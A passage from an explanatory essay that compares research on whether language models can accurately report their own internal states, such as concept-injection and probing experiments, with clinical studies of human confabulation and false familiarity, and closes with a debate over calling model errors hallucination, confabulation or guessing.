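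To test this, Lindsey added a vector for a concept to a model's activity, told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Random vectors were detected less often, in 9 of 100 trials, even at a greater strength.

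Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and the model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than from a direct tendency to say a word. The experiments provide only indirect evidence that the last condition is met.

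*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) discusses a further worry, that an intervention might produce an accurate report without the report depending on the state it describes. Detecting an injection is relatively good evidence against this, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. When they injected a concept at the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies. It named the right concept in at most 13.9%, whichever layer they used. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts it named, about three-quarters were "apple". The model could detect something unusual but not identify it, and it filled in a common, concrete word. This closely parallels familiarity without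 recollection, although the model was reporting on its own activity rather than on a name.

These results also suggest that detecting an injection and naming it depend on more than one strength. In Qwen, detection was highest with injection at layer 30, while correct naming was highest at layer 70. But Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies, which were common when the injection was around layer 70. Injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model has detected anything. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often after injections in later layers.

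Some of the reports came only from a tendency to say yes. In one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it detected real injections in the same layers. Denials were unreliable too. When the models denied an injection, their middle layers often favored "yes" far more than in trials without an injection, and later layers suppressed the difference.

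The prompt's wording can also change the results. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found that adding a document about introspection to the prompt cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although a similar document helped Qwen models.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask whether models detect injections specifically or anything odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything into its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B often classified these trials as injections, even when "manipulation of the text" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test can't establish introspection, but not that models are incapable of it.

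A second experiment by Singh and colleagues bears more directly on familiar names. Earlier researchers had asked models to predict how strongly their internal activity would favor a stored fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when a prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier given only the initial vectors for the country and the false capital was right 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on simple properties, such as how often a name appears in text. A model could therefore seem to examine its own knowledge while relying only on how common a name is, much as people rely on the familiarity of a question.

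Information can also be present in a model long before the model can report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of the base model's training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The probe also did better than chance on a network with random weights, so the signal is easy to read, and a correct report of it is little evidence that the model can access the rest of its activity.

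A model's reports about itself can become more trustworthy with training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much each cared about a washing machine's noise. They never trained it to describe those preferences. Early on, its choices matched the intended preferences well (correlation 0.82), but its descriptions hardly matched its choices (0.25). After more training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. In separate pairs of models, the models that described their preferences accurately also used more similar internal components for choosing and describing (average similarity 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the others).

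The same comparison could test a model's statement that it doesn't know where someone was born. If the statement depends only on the name being unfamiliar, it can be accurate without any check for the birthplace. It would then be a useful warning for obscure people but not for famous ones. People's feelings of knowing have a similar weakness, so the comparison with human memory doesn't fail just because a model's report is indirect. The greater problem is that the models' stated ratings predicted recall little better than chance in Xia and colleagues' tests.

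### Confabulation in patients

In confabulation, which clinicians call "honest lying", patients describe events that never happened, or that no longer apply, typically with conviction and without intending to deceive. Some act on what they say, for example setting off for a job they used to have. McCormick and colleagues link confabulation to damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Amnesia alone isn't enough to make someone confabulate, since they know of no equivalent in patients with hippocampal damage, who generally have insight into their memory problems.

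Most confabulations are plausible. While waiting for a brain scan, a patient known as MG told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted to the neurology department. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that patients usually present a habit or repeated event as a single occasion, and that bizarre stories make up less than 5% of confabulations. In models' associated errors, a common association similarly replaces a specific fact, but confabulating patients mostly talk about their own lives.

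Patients who confabulate still say "I don't know" when someone asks who was president of Mexico in 1975, or what they did on March 13, 1985. This counts against an old explanation of confabulation, that patients fill gaps in memory to avoid embarrassment. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* accepts that gap-filling may explain some brief confabulations in conversation, but not those that patients act on. A language model that invents a birthday for an obscure person makes an error that even confabulating patients tend to avoid.

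In other accounts, the cause is failed monitoring. According to Morris Moscovitch and colleagues, people normally check what comes to mind against other things they know, and patients who can't do this accept the first idea as a memory. In a related proposal, a false memory can produce a "feeling of rightness", an immediate sense that the memory is correct, so the patient has no reason to check it. This feeling differs from a feeling of knowing, which concerns an answer the person hasn't yet retrieved.

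*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* supports the idea that people can keep the ability to check their memories without using it. After treatment, patients gave fewer false answers and were less certain of the few that remained. The researchers argue that such a quick recovery would be unlikely if the injury had destroyed the processes that check memories.

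Monitoring accounts of confabulation also have problems. One study found that a confabulating patient and patients with frontal damage who didn't confabulate were equally poor at telling real events from imagined ones. Dalla Barba and La Corte also object that these theories treat the frontal lobe as a small person inspecting memories. They propose that damaged areas send distorted information to a hippocampus that still works at least partly, and that patients experience the result as a memory. Researchers on confabulation, like researchers on models, therefore disagree about whether the main fault is in what memory supplies or in the check on it.

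The closest human parallel to the steering experiments is a rarer condition in which new places and television programs feel familiar. In *Disordered recognition memory*, Moulin (2013) studied 13 older people with this condition, most of whom had dementia. One called a repairman because the television seemed to repeat everything. The patients were overconfident and often invented details to support the feeling, such as having sat in the same chair before. Moulin expected faulty recollection, but the tests suggested that recollection was relatively intact and that the patients used it to justify false familiarity. When Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B toward familiarity, it similarly wrote biographies of athletes who didn't exist.

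False familiarity alone doesn't usually lead to false beliefs, since healthy people with déjà vu know that something is wrong. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* describes confabulation as a story that fits a person's experience but that they don't hold to the usual standards of consistency. On this view, false familiarity leads to a false belief only when checking fails too. The equivalent in a model would be a known-entity signal combined with a weak tendency to abstain.

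### Hallucination, confabulation or guess

Critics of the word "hallucination" point out that in medicine it means perceiving something that isn't there, whereas a model that gives a false birthplace hasn't misperceived anything. They prefer "confabulation", which refers to a false statement made without intent to deceive. Others object that confabulation is a symptom of illness and say that models are guessing, like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Among researchers, Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination", while Smith and colleagues and Kazei use "confabulation".

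*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* offers a way to separate some of these cases. It compares confabulation to hallucination, in which what a person seems to see doesn't correspond to the scene in front of them, and misremembering to illusion, in which the person sees a real scene inaccurately. A language model's claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago would then be closer to misremembering, because it distorts a real connection between him and the city, while a biography of an invented athlete would be closer to confabulation.

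Because DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, "guess" describes its answers better than "confabulation" does. "Guess" fits less well when a model confidently repeats one false association. The word can also imply that the model represents its own uncertainty, and Ferrando and colleagues found an uncertainty feature that suggests models sometimes do this. Confabulating patients usually have no doubts, so "confabulation" describes what a model writes better than it describes the model's internal state.

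Most definitions of confabulation require a confabulated statement to be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that they shouldn't, because the same process can produce a true statement by luck. On this view, a model that has never learned a sprinter's birthplace but happens to answer "Rome" correctly has confabulated, and a test that counts only wrong answers would miss it.
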